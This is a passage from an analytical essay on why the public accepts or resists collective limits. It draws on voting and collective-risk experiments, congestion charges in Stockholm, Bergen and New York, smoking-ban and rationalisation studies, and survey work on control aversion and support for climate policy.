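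Voting also had a drawback that doesn't show up when comparing only groups with the rule. People who wanted the rule but saw the other members reject it gave 1.6 fewer tokens than they did when the experimenters hadn't introduced one. Willing people may conclude from a failed vote that the others don't intend to do their share. If so, holding a vote can leave a group worse off than never raising the question.

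The participants also answered questions about their values. Those who believed more strongly in obeying authority gave more under the imposed rule than under the vote, while those who scored below average on this belief gave about the same under both. This comparison is between people in the same country, so it is better evidence for the role of values than a contrast between China and Europe. It is still only a correlation, because the experiment did not assign people their values.

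Political culture can't be the whole explanation. Dannenberg and Gallier describe two experiments with German students in which choosing a weak rule made little difference either. In one of them, the students had played ten rounds together before voting. Dannenberg and Gallier suggest that these students already knew how cooperative their group was, so they learned little from the vote. But the Brown students had also played ten rounds first, and their vote did have an effect.

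### Groups that vote against useful rules

People may comply better with rules they choose, but they often reject rules that would help them. Across the studies that Dannenberg and Gallier reviewed, between a third and two-thirds of individuals or groups typically adopted a helpful rule when they first voted. The share often rose above 80% when they could vote repeatedly. In one experiment, 62% of groups chose to play without any punishments or rewards, and their members contributed 27% of their money. Another 13% of groups allowed members to punish one another, and their members contributed 81%. Because so many groups reject helpful rules, Dannenberg and Gallier do not conclude that letting people choose is better than imposing a rule.

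People are especially reluctant to adopt a rule that has a fixed cost everyone must pay, even when the gains from extra cooperation would often cover it. They are also especially reluctant when the rule leaves out some people who still share its benefits, as a treaty does when some countries refuse to sign. In one exception, Kingsley and Brown (2014) found in *Endogenous and costly institutional deterrence* that groups readily imposed costly and strict rules on themselves, and that the gains more than covered the cost.

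The improvement with repeated voting is a problem for anticipatory limits. Participants came to support rules after watching cooperation fail without them, and could then vote again. A society may have to vote before it has seen such a failure, and if it wrongly rejects a limit, it may pass the point of no return before it can vote again.

### Known and unknown dangers

In another group of experiments, participants know from the start that they risk losing money if they don't cooperate enough. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave each member of a group of six students €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. The group needed to collect €120, an average of €20 each. If it fell short, the students had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending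 on the group, of losing whatever they had kept. They never got their contributions back.

Suppose the group will succeed if everyone pays €20 and will fail if one person pays nothing. A student who pays keeps €20 for certain. A student who pays nothing keeps either €40 or nothing, which is worth €4 on average if the risk of losing the money is 90%, €20 if it is 50% and €36 if it is 10%. A student who cares only about the average should therefore pay at 90%, be indifferent at 50% and refuse at 10%.

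Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. Most of the groups that failed at 90% fell only slightly short, so they paid nearly the full cost of prevention and still faced that risk. A high, well-understood risk made people contribute much more, but it did not ensure that enough of them did so in time.

The students in this experiment knew exactly how much was enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know. Players in groups of ten could contribute chips to prevent a catastrophe that would cost each of them €15. Before contributing, they proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but the pledges weren't binding. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200.

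Most groups avoided the catastrophe when they knew the threshold. They also did well when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed and catastrophe was almost certain. Players in these groups still proposed and agreed on ambitious targets, but then gave much less than the targets required, so their agreement was a poor predictor of what they would contribute.

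The result matches Barrett's model. Each of the more expensive chips cost a player €1 to give and returned 5 cents to that player. With 100 equally likely thresholds, one more chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point, which was worth another 15 cents to the player. A player who gave one of these chips therefore gave up €1 for a personal gain of about 20 cents.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided catastrophe when the range was narrow and nearly always failed when it was wide. By the arithmetic above, cooperation should become worthwhile once the range is narrower than about 16 chips, so narrowing it from 100 chips to 30 would not be enough.

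### Voting for people who come later

The players in these games would suffer the loss themselves, but Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, studied people who could only protect others. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for another group of five. Otherwise, the later groups got nothing. The first group had no selfish reason to hold back, since later players could not reward or punish it.

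When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, although most of them did not take too much. If one player takes 20 and the other four take 10 each, the total is 60, enough to leave the next group with nothing. In other groups, each player voted for an amount and everyone received the median vote. These groups consistently preserved the pool. Voting let a restrained majority limit what the greedy minority took. It also assured players who would hold back only if others did the same that their sacrifice would not be wasted.

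The vote worked only when it bound everyone, because players who weren't bound could still take enough to destroy the pool. The experiment supports Hardin's idea of coercion agreed by a majority, even when the majority won't benefit. It gives less reason to expect success from a voluntary agreement among most countries or firms, where one or two outsiders can do the damage alone.

### From the laboratory to societies

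Participants in these experiments played for real but small sums. The Brown students earned about $25 for little more than half an hour, and the average villager in Colombia earned slightly more than a day's minimum wage. Nobody stood to lose a business or a career, and participants usually faced identical payoffs. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about limits that threaten some people's livelihoods, as truckers believed the 55 mph speed limit threatened theirs.

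A computer that imposes a fine at random is also an odd substitute for a government, because it has no record of keeping or breaking promises and gives no reasons for its decisions. If compliance depends on trust in the authority, as Levi argues, the gap between chosen and imposed rules could be smaller or larger in real politics than in the experiment. Dal Bó and colleagues think their results are most useful for small settings such as villages, firms and academic departments. A person with one vote in four has much more influence over a rule than a citizen with one vote in millions.

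Short experiments can also mislead about whether compliance lasts. If the Colombian experiment had ended after three rounds, the quota would have looked like a success, but it failed within about nine rounds, all in a two-hour session. Even the longer experiments measured mostly contributions and votes to adopt a rule. They seldom show whether people would keep a burdensome rule for years after the danger was no longer visible.

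Different groups of participants cooperate by different amounts, but they tend to respond to the rules in similar ways. In China, factory workers gave 74% of their tokens under the imposed rule, while students gave 45%, probably in part because the workers already belonged to the same teams. Both groups gave more under the imposed rule than when they could vote. A laboratory figure such as 72% therefore can't predict a country's compliance, but a difference that appears among both students and workers is more likely to hold elsewhere.

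The failures with unknown thresholds are harder to dismiss, because ten equal players did not prevent a loss they would suffer within the hour, even though they could exchange proposals. Governments have more time to negotiate and can build institutions that the players lacked, but they disagree about who should pay, and many of the officials who decide will have left office before the harm occurs.

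## Public opinion before and after a limit takes effect

Most laboratory experiments have people live with a rule for only an hour or two, but some cities have had congestion charges for many years. Drivers pay to enter the centre at busy times, and researchers have polled residents before and after the charges began. Support usually falls as the start approaches and rises once drivers are paying. Whether a government would be wise to impose a limit first and wait for approval to follow depends on why opinion changes, which researchers dispute.

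### Stockholm's trial and referendum

Before Sweden's 2002 elections, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. The Social Democrats then needed the Green Party's support to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging in the capital. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, reports that 39% of newspaper articles on the subject were negative and only 3% positive. Opponents called for a referendum, confident of winning it, but it was held after the trial, which Eliasson considers crucial. Just before the trial, only 34% of those with an opinion supported the charge, so an earlier vote would probably have ended the plan.

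Stockholm's trial of congestion charges ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed a line around the inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012). Traffic across the line fell by 28% in the first month and then settled at a little over 20% below its 2005 level. Congestion fell by 30–50%.

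In six surveys, researchers asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. These are the shares in favour, leaving out the undecided:

| Survey | In favour |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% |
| 2005, shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charge became permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2011 | 68% |

The early surveys covered the whole county, and the later ones covered only the city or its urban core. Eliasson found that this made a difference of about three percentage points, far too little to account for the rise. Undecided respondents matter more, as their share grew from 8% in 2006 to about 20% in 2007. Perhaps people stopped forming opinions about the charge once it was no longer controversial.

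In September 2006, 53% of voters in the City of Stockholm voted to keep the charge. About half of the neighbouring municipalities also held votes, and a majority of the city and municipal votes combined was against it. But those municipalities were more hostile to the charge than the rest of the county, and their votes had no legal force. The centre-right parties that won the elections held at the same time had promised to respect the city's result, and they brought the charge back in August 2007.

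A funding deal made that promise easier to keep. The charge was legally a national tax, but regional politicians negotiated a ten-year transport package worth about €10 billion, with the charge's revenue reserved for a new bypass. By late 2013 the former opponents had agreed to raise the charge substantially. Börjesson and colleagues conclude that public approval alone would not have won over the politicians, who also had to settle who controlled the revenue.

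### Why opinion changed in Stockholm

The most common explanation for the rise in acceptance is that people saw the benefits. Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010), in *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*, surveyed Stockholm residents before and after the trial. Afterwards, people thought the charge had reduced congestion, pollution and parking problems more, and raised their costs less, than they had expected. Schuitema and colleagues conclude that acceptance rose because people experienced these benefits. But people who come to like a charge for some other reason may also judge its effects more favourably.

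Eliasson's surveys help to separate the two because they tracked beliefs about the charge as well as support for it. Belief in its benefits rose only slightly in 2006, while support rose by 19 points. Over the next year support rose by another 12 points and belief did not change. By 2011 support was at its highest, although belief had fallen back to about its 2004 level. Support also rose among people with the same beliefs. It went from a low of 35% to a peak of 77% among those who thought the charge had "some benefits", and more than tripled from its lowest point among those who thought the charge had no effect.

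Perhaps people had instead overestimated how much the charge would burden them. Many misjudged how much their lives would change, and even how much they had changed. During the trial, 24% of car owners said they were driving across the charging boundary less often. Their answers imply that private car trips fell by 5% to 10%, when the actual fall was about 30%. Drivers had not noticed roughly three-quarters of the reduction they made, and people have little reason to resent a sacrifice they don't notice. Among drivers who often paid the charge, support rose from 15% to 53%. But support changed in the same way among people without a car, who would not have to pay, and before the trial it fell most among those who didn't expect to pay.

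A third explanation is that people favour whatever arrangement they already have. Before the charge, drivers compare a definite payment with a promised saving of time, and the payment seems larger. Once they are used to paying, abolishing the charge would mean losing the time they save, and people tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. A driver who opposed introducing the charge can therefore later oppose scrapping it.

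*Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2017) compares residents of Stockholm and Gothenburg with those of Helsinki and Lyon, which had no congestion charge. Attitudes to the environment, taxes, inequality and the use of prices to allocate scarce goods were similar in the four cities and had similar effects on how people said they would vote. In Gothenburg, support for the charge rose from 33% two months before it began in January 2013 to 50% ten months after, while people's general attitudes hardly changed. Hess and Börjesson conclude that support rose mainly because people accepted the status quo.

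They reach this conclusion largely by ruling out alternatives, and "a preference for the status quo" is partly just another name for the pattern. They also surveyed different people in the two years, so they could not observe whether anyone changed their mind. Asking people to recall whether their views changed doesn't help much either. In Stockholm, 29% of respondents in 2006 said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but when researchers asked in 2007 about changes during 2006, only 13% said so.

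Visible benefits probably explain part of the rise in support during the Stockholm trial, but they do not explain the rise that followed. Eliasson suggests that opinion could change so much because most people lack firm views on the efficient use of road space, so they tend to dislike a charge if it reminds them of a tax and like it if it reminds them of environmental protection. If this is right, opinion should change less on subjects where people already have strong convictions.

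### Bergen and New York

In Bergen, Norway, public support rose after the city introduced a toll, but not after it raised the rush-hour toll 30 years later. When the city put a ring of toll booths around its centre in 1986, 54% of residents opposed it and 13% supported it. Within a year, 50% supported it and 36.5% opposed it. In February 2016, the city raised the toll by 80% in the rush hour and cut it by 24% at other times. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* describes five telephone surveys of at least 600 residents each, two before the change and three in the two years after it. Congestion and travel times fell substantially, but support did not rise overall.

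Support tended to be higher in the boroughs where delays had fallen most. Residents of the outer boroughs complained that they were paying much of the cost of public transport that did little for them. A protest movement called "Enough is enough!" marched against the tolls and announced that it would run for the city council. Bergen had charged tolls for thirty years, so familiarity alone was not enough to make raising them easy. The borough figures suggest that support depended more on the benefits people saw where they lived.

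New York took even longer to introduce its charge. Streetsblog New York City's *Poll* (2019) reported that 52% of state residents supported the idea. By August 2024 Governor Kathy Hochul had paused the plan, and 59% of voters wanted her to stop it permanently, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2024). She went ahead with it, and since January 2025 most drivers have paid $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan during the day.

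In December 2024, city voters opposed the charge by 56% to 32%. By March they favoured it by 42% to 35%, according to Siena College surveys reported in Newsmax's *Poll* (2025). Some of that change may reflect views of the president rather than of the charge. According to Streetsblog New York City's *Siena Poll* (2025), the March question asked whether the charge should remain despite the Trump administration's attempt to end it.

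Statewide opinion stopped improving. Siena College (2025) found that voters favoured eliminating the charge by 41% to 39% in May and by 44% to 37% a month later, although more city voters still wanted to keep it than to end it. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) used Google Maps data to show that the charge did raise speeds in the zone by 11% and make many trips outside it faster. But the gain on each trip outside was small, and a suburban driver who saves a few seconds may never connect them with a toll in Manhattan.

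The charge nevertheless survived its first test in a state election. In November 2026 Hochul defeated Bruce Blakeman, who had promised to end it, and won even Nassau County, where Blakeman was county executive. *Election Recap* (2026), published by Streetsblog New York City, which campaigns for such charges, treats the result as a victory for the charge. People vote for a governor for many other reasons, so the result is better evidence that the charge had stopped being a serious political danger than that voters had come to approve of it.

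### Smoking bans and imagined laws

Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) argue in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* that the pattern extends well beyond roads. They think reactance is strongest while a rule is only planned and fades once it is in force.

The largest source used by Granulo and colleagues is a European survey of 49,674 people in 26 countries. Respondents in 2005 and 2006 rated their opposition to smoking bans from one to four, according to Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*. Three countries introduced bans in indoor workplaces between the two surveys. Average opposition fell by 17% in Scotland and 6% in Belgium, but did not fall significantly in Spain. Granulo and colleagues suspect that the argument continued in Spain because its ban was partial and more permissive. Surveys about seat belt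 laws in the United States and stricter speed limits in the Netherlands also showed more resistance before the rules took effect than after, according to Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025).

Surveys like these can't rule out other causes, such as a health campaign in the same year. The researchers therefore added six experiments with 4,629 people in Britain and Germany. Some participants read that a policy would begin in a year, while others read that the same policy had begun a year ago. The policies included higher taxes on cars, alcohol or meat, compulsory vaccination, a speed limit on German motorways and a ban on commuting by car. On average, resistance was 16% lower when the policy was described as already in place. This held regardless of how people felt about vaccination or speed limits in general. The difference was smaller for the speed limit than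 for the vaccine, and smaller for the meat tax than for the other taxes.

Granulo and colleagues propose that people think about their personal losses before a change takes effect and more about society's gains afterwards. Three experiments on the commuting ban support this. People who read about a future ban thought more about their own losses. Those who had to write about personal losses became more resistant to the ban, while those who read about its intended benefits to health, safety and the environment became less resistant.

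The effect is modest. On the six-point scale for anger at the government, a 16% drop turns a rating of 4 into about 3.4, so many people would still be angry. The experiments also did not involve anyone actually giving up a car. And participants who read that a ban had lasted a year could reasonably infer that it had caused no disaster, which would lower their resistance even if their attention had not shifted.

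Resistance can also do damage before it fades. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) found that in Germany and the United States, reactance to compulsory COVID-19 vaccination could make people less willing to get a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures. The economists Katrin Schmelz and Samuel Bowles found that enforcement made some Germans less willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19. In an epidemic, a few months of reduced cooperation may matter more than approval a year later.

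### Certain and uncertain restrictions

People may also come to view a rule more favourably once it seems inescapable, because they rationalise it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction if it is certain and resist it if it is not.

In the first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and students who thought it was only likely viewed them less favourably. Only frequent drivers reacted in these ways.

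The students might have reasoned that a law facing no opposition must be a good one. To check, the researchers asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, telling half that the ban was in the United States and half that it was in India. When the ban was certain to take effect, people told it was American said that using a phone in the car mattered less to them than people told it was Indian did. People told that officials might still reject the American ban said that using a phone in the car mattered more to them, even when the chance of rejection was small. The wording was the same for both countries, so it can't explain the difference.

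The samples were small, with about 25 people per group in the first experiment and about 32 in the second. In the first, the resistance to an uncertain law narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Laurin and colleagues also warn that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, even if they are certain to take effect.

The theory fits Spain, where the ban was incomplete, which Laurin and colleagues count as a form of uncertainty, and opposition persisted. It also fits Stockholm between the trial and the permanent charge, when support rose by 12 points with no change in belief about the charge's effects, much as rationalisation would predict. But the theory wrongly predicts resistance to the trial itself, because the charge had an end date and residents knew they could vote it down. Support rose by 19 points instead. In New York City, support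 also seems to have grown while the federal government was trying to end the charge.

People's opinion of a limit may depend more on whether it is in force than on whether it is certain to come. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared people's views just before and just after an expected change took effect. Laurin questioned 29 San Franciscans the day before a ban on plastic water bottles and 50 in the week after it began, and the second group liked the ban more. In Ontario, Laurin surveyed 127 smokers two days before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios and another 121 two days after. The second group reported having smoked less in those places in the past, as if the ban had changed little for them. The third study followed 621 Americans through the inauguration of Donald Trump in January 2017. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports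 that they were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about the new president as more negative.

A few days is too short for people to benefit much from a ban or to adapt their habits to it, so these studies help separate rationalisation from the other explanations. They can't show how long the change lasts. The San Francisco and Ontario studies also surveyed different people before and after, so some of the difference may come from who answered.

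Attempts to repeat older findings related to rationalisation have had mixed results. Piara, Lam and Feldman reran four scenarios from the study that first showed a preference for the status quo in experiments, and found clear support for that preference in three. Laurin and colleagues also drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their opinions to fit what they have already done. *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses the failure of the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat one of that theory's classic experiments. Neither replication tested whether certainty changes how people react to a restriction.

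### Limits that lost support

Hess and Börjesson list increases in support in virtually every city that has introduced a toll or charge, including London, Milan, Oslo and Singapore. Such a list leaves out failures such as Lyon, which introduced a charge in 1997 and soon abolished it because of public opposition. It also leaves out Edinburgh, Hong Kong and Greater Manchester, where proposals failed at various stages.

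Suppose twenty cities introduce a charge. After six months, support has risen by 15 points in ten of them and fallen by 15 points in the other ten, which then abolish it. A researcher who studies the surviving charges two years later will find that support rose in all of them, even though the average change across the twenty cities was zero. Governments are also likely to start in places where the limit has a good chance of working. Stockholm had added bus lines before its trial, so many drivers had a substitute from the first day.

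The experiments by Granulo and colleagues avoid this problem because they randomly assigned people to read about different versions of a policy. They suggest that people do view a limit more favourably once it is in force, but that this effect is much smaller than the change in Stockholm. There is less evidence from real measures than the famous cases imply. *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions*, which covers British measures to encourage walking and cycling, found that support grew after some of them were introduced, though unevenly across social groups, and that data from after the changes were limited.

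Prohibition is the clearest case of a limit that lasted for years and still failed. The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, took effect in January 1920. It looked permanent, because repeal would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the country had never repealed an amendment. Yet millions of people went on drinking, and the states completed repeal in December 1933.

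Prohibition lasted thirteen years, more than twice as long as Stockholm's charge had existed when its support reached 68%, so lasting a long time and seeming certain to stay can't be enough to make the public accept a limit. Historians can't follow approval of Prohibition year by year because modern opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s. The Depression strengthened the argument for legalizing alcohol to create jobs and raise taxes, and Prohibition might have lasted longer without it. But a limit that stays in force for decades will probably have to survive a crisis. The reason for a limit can also fade, as it did for British rationing after the war, when discontent grew.

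Prohibition was also a greater burden than a congestion charge, because it tried to remove something many people enjoyed and the legal substitutes were poor. Most people in Stockholm could avoid the charge or pay a few euros, and a smoking ban sends a smoker outside for ten minutes. Even a minor limit can provoke lasting anger if it disrupts a routine. *How do I carry all this now* describes strong public resistance to Chile's 2019 ban on plastic bags and traces it to the bags' role in everyday practices. Approval of a rule that turned out to be nearly harmless is therefore weak evidence that people would come to accept a rule that took away their income.

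The explanations also lead to different expectations for limits imposed before a harm occurs. Drivers in Stockholm could see emptier roads within days, but people who accept a limit in advance may never see what it prevented. Such a limit may never become popular if opinion improves because people see benefits, as the Bergen boroughs suggest. It could still gain support, even without visible success, if people simply get used to what they have, as the later Stockholm surveys suggest.

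Either way, a government has to act when support is likely to be near its lowest. Hochul's pause shows how easily low support can delay a limit. In New York the delay only prolonged traffic jams, but where a harm can become irreversible, a delay could mean the limit comes too late. Stockholm got through the low point by promising a trial and a vote. That promise is harder to use when the harm is ten years away, because in a seven-month trial voters would see all of the limit's drawbacks and almost none of its benefits.

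## Surveys on enforcement, fairness and whether others are bound

The Stockholm surveys asked people how they would vote on the congestion charge, but not whether drivers minded leaving the car at home. People can vote for a rule while resenting what it makes them do. Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, looked for this resentment by asking about the same behavior twice, once as a recommendation and once as an enforced rule.

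### Recommended or enforced

In April 2022, Schmelz and Bowles surveyed 3,306 Germans online, using quotas to match the adult population by age, gender, education and region. They asked about five ways to cut carbon emissions: heating the living room to no more than 21°C, limiting meat, not driving in city centres, not taking short flights, and avoiding products with a large carbon footprint. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed with doing each themselves, first if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, then if the government required it and checked compliance.

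When the room temperature limit was voluntary, 63% of respondents agreed with keeping to it (answering 3 or 4). When it was enforced, 25% did, and the share who did not agree at all rose from 11% to 43%. Agreement also fell under enforcement for the other four measures. The enforced limit on meat met the most opposition, from about three-fifths of respondents.

Schmelz and Bowles wanted agreement in this survey to show whether people were comfortable with doing what a rule required, not whether they would obey the rule, approve of it or leave it in place. They made this distinction because people may obey a rule they hate if the penalty is high enough, or support one they personally find a nuisance. The 25% figure therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of Germans would break a heating limit or vote against it.

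The 63% may also be too high, since people can agree with a recommendation without committing to anything. They can follow it on most days and turn up the heating when a child is ill, which an enforced limit might not allow. Some of the fall from 63% to 25% could come from losing such exceptions rather than from resentment of the government. In earlier rounds of the survey, agreement with voluntary Covid measures accurately predicted how many people later got vaccinated or installed a contact tracing app, but nobody has made the same check for heating.

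Schmelz and Bowles also asked 1,976 of the respondents about five Covid measures: using a tracing app, getting vaccinated, limiting contacts, limiting travel and wearing a mask. Enforcement reduced agreement with these too, but the average drop was 52% larger for the climate measures. One reason may be that governments could present masks and vaccines as a way to regain the freedom to travel and meet people, which is harder to do with turning down the heating at home.

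### Freedom, effectiveness and alternatives

The feeling that an enforced rule "restricts my freedom" was the best predictor of control aversion for all five climate measures. A minority of respondents felt this way about each measure, from 25% for short flights to 48% for meat. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that Germans minded a limit on short flights less because trains are a good substitute.

People who thought a measure worked were usually less averse to its enforcement. Those who strongly believed that masks and travel limits worked even agreed with them more when they were enforced. But for limits on heating and meat, belief in effectiveness, trust in public institutions and concern about the climate made no difference to aversion to enforcement. Schmelz and Bowles call these two limits invasive because they affect a person's body. They also warn that aversion may shape belief, since a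 keen driver may find it comfortable to believe that car bans don't work.

Altruistic people agreed more with the voluntary measures, but enforcement also reduced their agreement more. Crowding out would produce this pattern, because selfish people have no public-spirited motive that a rule could weaken.

Only a minority of respondents agreed more under enforcement. Schmelz and Bowles had reasoned that enforcement should reassure people who fear being exploited by free-riders, and Schelling's hockey player likewise expected nobody to mind a helmet rule that applied to everyone. Agreement barely changed when the wording stressed the punishment of free-riders or presented a smaller carbon footprint as a shared moral duty. This lack of effect is only weak evidence against Sen's theory, because a sentence in a questionnaire gives much less assurance than seeing others comply. It may also matter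 that hockey players can see each other's helmets, while a government could check living room temperatures only by intruding into homes.

### How a resented ban could still work

Schmelz and Bowles do not conclude that governments should give up mandates. In their model, drivers keep their petrol cars because electric cars are expensive as long as few people own them. Low ownership also keeps chargers scarce, and factories make too few electric cars to bring the price down.

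Suppose an electric car costs €3,000 a year more than a petrol car when nobody else has one, and this gap shrinks by €100 for each percentage point of drivers who own one. Suppose also that every driver would pay up to €1,000 a year extra to help the climate. Drivers would switch voluntarily once 20% had done so, but nobody would switch first.

Now the city bans petrol cars from its centre. The ban costs the owner of a petrol car €3,500 a year in taxis and fares, and it annoys drivers so much that they will no longer pay anything for the climate. They still switch to electric cars when they replace their old ones, because €3,500 is more than €3,000. Once 30% of drivers have electric cars, electric cars are cheaper even for people who have stopped caring about the climate, and the city can lift the ban.

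A weak ban could backfire. If it cost petrol drivers only €500 a year but annoyed them as much as a stronger one, they would not switch until 25% of drivers had electric cars, compared with 20% if the city had done nothing. In the worst case that Schmelz and Bowles consider, resentment is so strong that electric cars remain common only under a permanent ban.

In the model, a temporary ban can work despite control aversion, but a real one might not. A real ban would also have to survive elections while people gradually replace their cars. Schmelz and Bowles worry that resentment of one rule may reduce support for others, as they think happened when anger about Covid mandates turned into hostility towards health workers and scientists. They did not measure this effect in the survey.

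Milder policies can cause resentment too. In *Germans associate outgoing coalition's climate policy with state control, high costs*, McGovan (2024) reports on an analysis that found many Germans linked climate policy with state control and feared they couldn't afford it. The analysts particularly criticised the country's reliance on a carbon price, which bans nothing.

### Whether control aversion fades

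Granulo and colleagues found that people resisted policies less once they were in force. Schmelz and Bowles, however, report that control aversion to Covid measures stayed very stable across four rounds of surveys in two years, even though the rules and the severity of the pandemic kept changing. They see no evidence that simply living with climate mandates would make people mind them much less.

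Both findings could be right, because Granulo and colleagues compared reactions to a policy before and after it began, while Schmelz and Bowles compared how people felt about doing something voluntarily and under enforcement. Suppose that a year after a heating limit began, agreement had risen from 25% to 45% for the enforced version and from 63% to 83% for the voluntary one. Agreement would be 20 points higher for both versions, but enforcement would still reduce it by 38 points.

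The Covid surveys are also a poor test of whether people get used to a rule. Germany never made vaccination compulsory for all adults, and its tracing app stayed voluntary, so after two years respondents were still judging hypothetical rules. Germans did have to wear masks, and enforced mask-wearing met the least opposition of the ten measures. That could be because people had got used to it, or because a mask is less invasive than an injection.

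To settle the question, researchers would need to follow the same people from before a real limit begins until a year or two afterwards, in places that adopt it and in similar places that don't. In each survey, they would ask how people felt about the behavior if it were voluntary and if it were enforced, and how they would vote on the rule. They would also record what people did, using heating meters for example. If agreement with the behavior when enforced rose to match agreement when voluntary, that would show that control aversion fades. If people came to support the rule but the gap remained, the rule might survive a referendum and still need inspectors to make people comply.

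Germany came close to providing such a test, because the survey took place shortly before an energy crisis led to actual policies limiting room temperatures. Surveying the same people again afterwards would have been informative, although by then the war in Ukraine had given them another reason to save gas.

### What predicts support for climate rules

Approval of a rule depends heavily on whether people think it is fair and will work. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, covered 89 datasets on climate taxes and laws, with 119,465 participants in 33 countries. It gives these correlations with support, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one:

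| | Correlation with support |
|---|---|
| Believing the policy is fair | 0.65 |
| Believing the policy is effective | 0.54 |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 |
| Trust | 0.23 |
| Knowledge about climate change | 0.14 |
| Income | 0.04 |

Fairness can account for about 42% of the differences in support, and trust for about 5%, based on the squares of their correlations with support. Support was most closely tied to whether people thought a policy distributed its burdens fairly between groups (a correlation of 0.73), and much less to whether they thought it was fair to themselves (0.17). Trust in the institutions that carry out policies, such as courts and agencies, had a correlation of 0.43, about twice that of trust in politicians. Beliefs about fairness and effectiveness were also more closely tied to support for regulations than to support for taxes and other economic policies.

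The figure for fairness probably overstates its influence, because calling a policy fair can be another way of saying that one supports it. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries about a ban on combustion-engine cars, a green infrastructure programme, and a carbon tax with the revenue paid back in cash. It found a correlation of 0.89 between considering a policy fair and supporting it.

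Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in support for these three policies each belief explained. Beliefs about whether the policies would reduce emissions and pollution explained 24%, the belief that one's own household would lose explained 15%, and the belief that poor people would lose explained 8%. Trust in the government explained only 1.6%. Income, politics, car use and other personal characteristics together explained 17%, so it is hard to predict from them whether someone will support a rule.

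People might have adjusted their beliefs to suit their opinion of the policies. To check, the researchers paid 1,000 Americans for correct answers, and their beliefs were still just as closely related to their support for the policies. The researchers also showed videos to randomly chosen respondents in all 20 countries. One video described the damage that climate change would do in the viewer's country. Another explained how the three policies worked, what they would cost and who would gain or lose.

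The video about damage made people more willing to sign a petition and to donate to reforestation, but hardly changed their support for the policies. The video about the policies raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico, by an average of 27% of its starting level. In high-income countries, where 37% supported the tax, that would be a rise of ten percentage points.

This suggests that explaining an anticipatory limit can matter more than repeating warnings about the danger. But at least three-quarters of respondents in every country already considered climate change an important problem, so a warning could do little to raise concern. It might do more for a danger that most people have never heard of.

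Despite control aversion, people often prefer bans to charges. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that 60% of people in high-income countries supported banning polluting cars from city centres, while 37% supported a tax on fossil fuels. Germans were less enthusiastic than most, but 49% supported the city-centre ban. Among Europeans asked about both, a ban on combustion-engine cars was more popular than a penalty of €10,000 or €100,000 for buying one. The researchers think this is because rich people can afford to pay a penalty, while a ban affects everyone. Some people evidently approve of a limit on everyone even though they would not enjoy obeying it.

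### Whether fair procedures produce compliance

Fairness can also mean the way an authority makes and applies its decisions. The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since 1990 that people obey the law mainly because they consider the authorities legitimate, and less because they fear punishment. In his account, people judge legitimacy largely by whether officials listen to them, treat them with respect and apply the rules neutrally. If he is right, a government that can't compensate people for what they lose under a limit could still get them to comply by hearing their objections and enforcing the limit evenly.

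In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the evidence on whether fair treatment leads people to obey the law, most of which concerned the police. They agreed that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate usually report obeying the law more. But they concluded that researchers had not shown that fair treatment causes people to comply. Someone brought up to respect the law, for example, may obey it and think well of the police however the police treat them. To test this, researchers would have to change how officials treat people and then record whether those people break fewer laws.

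In the experiment at Brown University, choosing the fine by vote caused its supporters to cooperate more. But voting differs from getting a respectful hearing from an official, so the result supports Tyler only indirectly.

### Whether other countries join

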